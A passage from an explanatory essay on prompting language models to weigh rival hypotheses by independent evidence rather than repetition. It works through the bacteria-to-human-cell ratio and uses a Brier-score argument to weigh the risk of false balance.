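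The rule needs some voters who know the truth and also know that others don't. A hundred samples from one model include no such group because they all come from the same weights. A sample with the answer "about equal" is based on the same training data as the rest. Different models could in principle supply an informed minority, but those trained on much the same text often have the same gaps.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models are much better at predicting how other models will answer than at identifying which answers are right. They suggest using these predictions as a warning. If a model predicts that nearly every other model will agree but has no evidence to cite, the program could search for documents or pass the question to a person.

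### Asking for rivals, evidence and probabilities

A user can also ask a model to set out the competing hypotheses before it chooses one. The following instruction tries to bring out a well-supported minority hypothesis without treating every unpopular claim as a serious rival:

> List each answer that has substantial evidence of its own. If only one does, say so. For each answer, name the studies or observations behind it, with their sizes, and count sources that rely on the same data as one. State what result would count against it. Then give a probability to each answer and to "none of these", so that the total is 100%. Don't raise an answer's probability because many sources repeat it or because you have listed it.

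Suppose someone in 2016 uses this instruction to ask for the ratio of bacteria to human cells in the body, counting all human cells. The prompt contains ten documents. Nine give ten to one, and all nine trace back to the estimate from 1972. The tenth is the revised estimate. A good answer might contain this table:

| Answer | Independent evidence | What would count against it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
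| About equal | Fourteen measurements of bacterial density, and several kinds of measurement of the colon's volume | Colon contents with a very different density from stool | 90% |
| About ten to one | One calculation from two round numbers | A colon that holds much less than a litre | 2% |
| None of these | No direct measurement, but all the density figures come from stool | Agreement from a method that doesn't use stool | 8% |

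The nine documents count as one calculation, which the model can check in its answer. Replacing the assumed litre of gut contents with the measured 0.4 litres lowers the count from 100 trillion bacteria to 40 trillion. Replacing the 10 trillion human cells with 30 trillion then gives a ratio of about 1.3 bacteria to each human cell. The old bacterial density was about right, and the error came from the gut volume and the human cell count. A ratio of ten to one would require about 300 trillion bacteria, about 7.5 times the revised count.

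The percentages are still a judgement. Another careful reader might give "none of these" 15%, depending on how much she worried about the stool samples. But she could see where she disagreed with the model, which she couldn't do if it had answered only "about equal".

### What the instruction can be expected to gain

The measured gains come from experiments on separate parts of such an instruction. Asking for several answers at once helps a model produce more of the valid ones, as it did when researchers asked for famous physicists. Asking about sources reduces repetition bias but doesn't remove it. The experiment with tosses, in which models gave little weight to a rate reported without a count, supports asking for the size of each study.

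The final probabilities are the least reliable part. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked 20 models whether they expected to answer various questions correctly. For one representative model on each benchmark, it repeated the question 20 times. The average judgement of all the models usually predicted that model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. So a stated confidence may mostly reflect how hard a question looks to models in general. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence tracked agreement nearly as well as it tracked accuracy. A model could therefore follow the rest of the instruction and still assign probabilities by popularity.

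One way around this is to have the model judge each study separately and let a program combine the results into final odds using Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of a hundred documents, the model would have to recognise that ninety of them described one study and estimate how strongly each study supported its answer. Any mistake about which studies are independent would affect the final odds, but a reader could find and correct it.

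Users can also test whether the model is counting documents by removing eight of the nine that give the old ratio and asking again in a new conversation. The evidence is the same, so the probabilities should barely change. If "ten to one" falls from 60% to 20%, repetition was affecting the answer, even if the model gave other reasons.

### The risk of false balance

Instructing a model to list rival claims can create false balance, which makes claims seem similarly supported when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A model required to give three explanations for the phases of the Moon will produce three, though the evidence supports only one. When researchers kept asking Qwen 2.5 for more physicists, it gave mostly invalid names, and asking for more hypotheses could have a similar effect.

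A table's layout can mislead even when its probabilities are right. If each answer gets one row, a claim with a 1% chance of being true takes up as much space as one with a 99% chance. A reader who remembers only that "there are two theories" has learned something false. For a settled question, a sentence giving the answer and its main evidence is usually more accurate than a table.

The Brier score can be used to compare this harm with the benefit. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being true, a model that reports $q$ has an expected penalty $(q-p)^2$ higher than if it had reported $p$. Suppose the leading answer on disputed questions has a 70% probability of being true, and the instruction leads the model to report 70% instead of 100%. This lowers the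 expected penalty by $0.3^2$, or 0.09, per question. If the instruction also leads the model to report 80% on settled questions, where the leading answer has a 99% probability of being true, it raises the expected penalty on those questions by $0.19^2$, or about 0.036, per question.

With these figures, the instruction does more harm than good once there are more than about two and a half settled questions for every disputed one. Ordinary users probably ask a much higher proportion of settled questions than that. A developer who put the instruction in every prompt could therefore make the model less accurate overall, even if the instruction worked perfectly on scientific disputes.

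The instruction above is meant to limit this by allowing the model to list just one answer and having it give evidence before probabilities. Developers would have to test whether that is enough on both settled and disputed questions. A good instruction should barely change the model's probabilities on settled questions. If it makes the model less certain that the Earth is round, for example, it is adding doubt without evidence.
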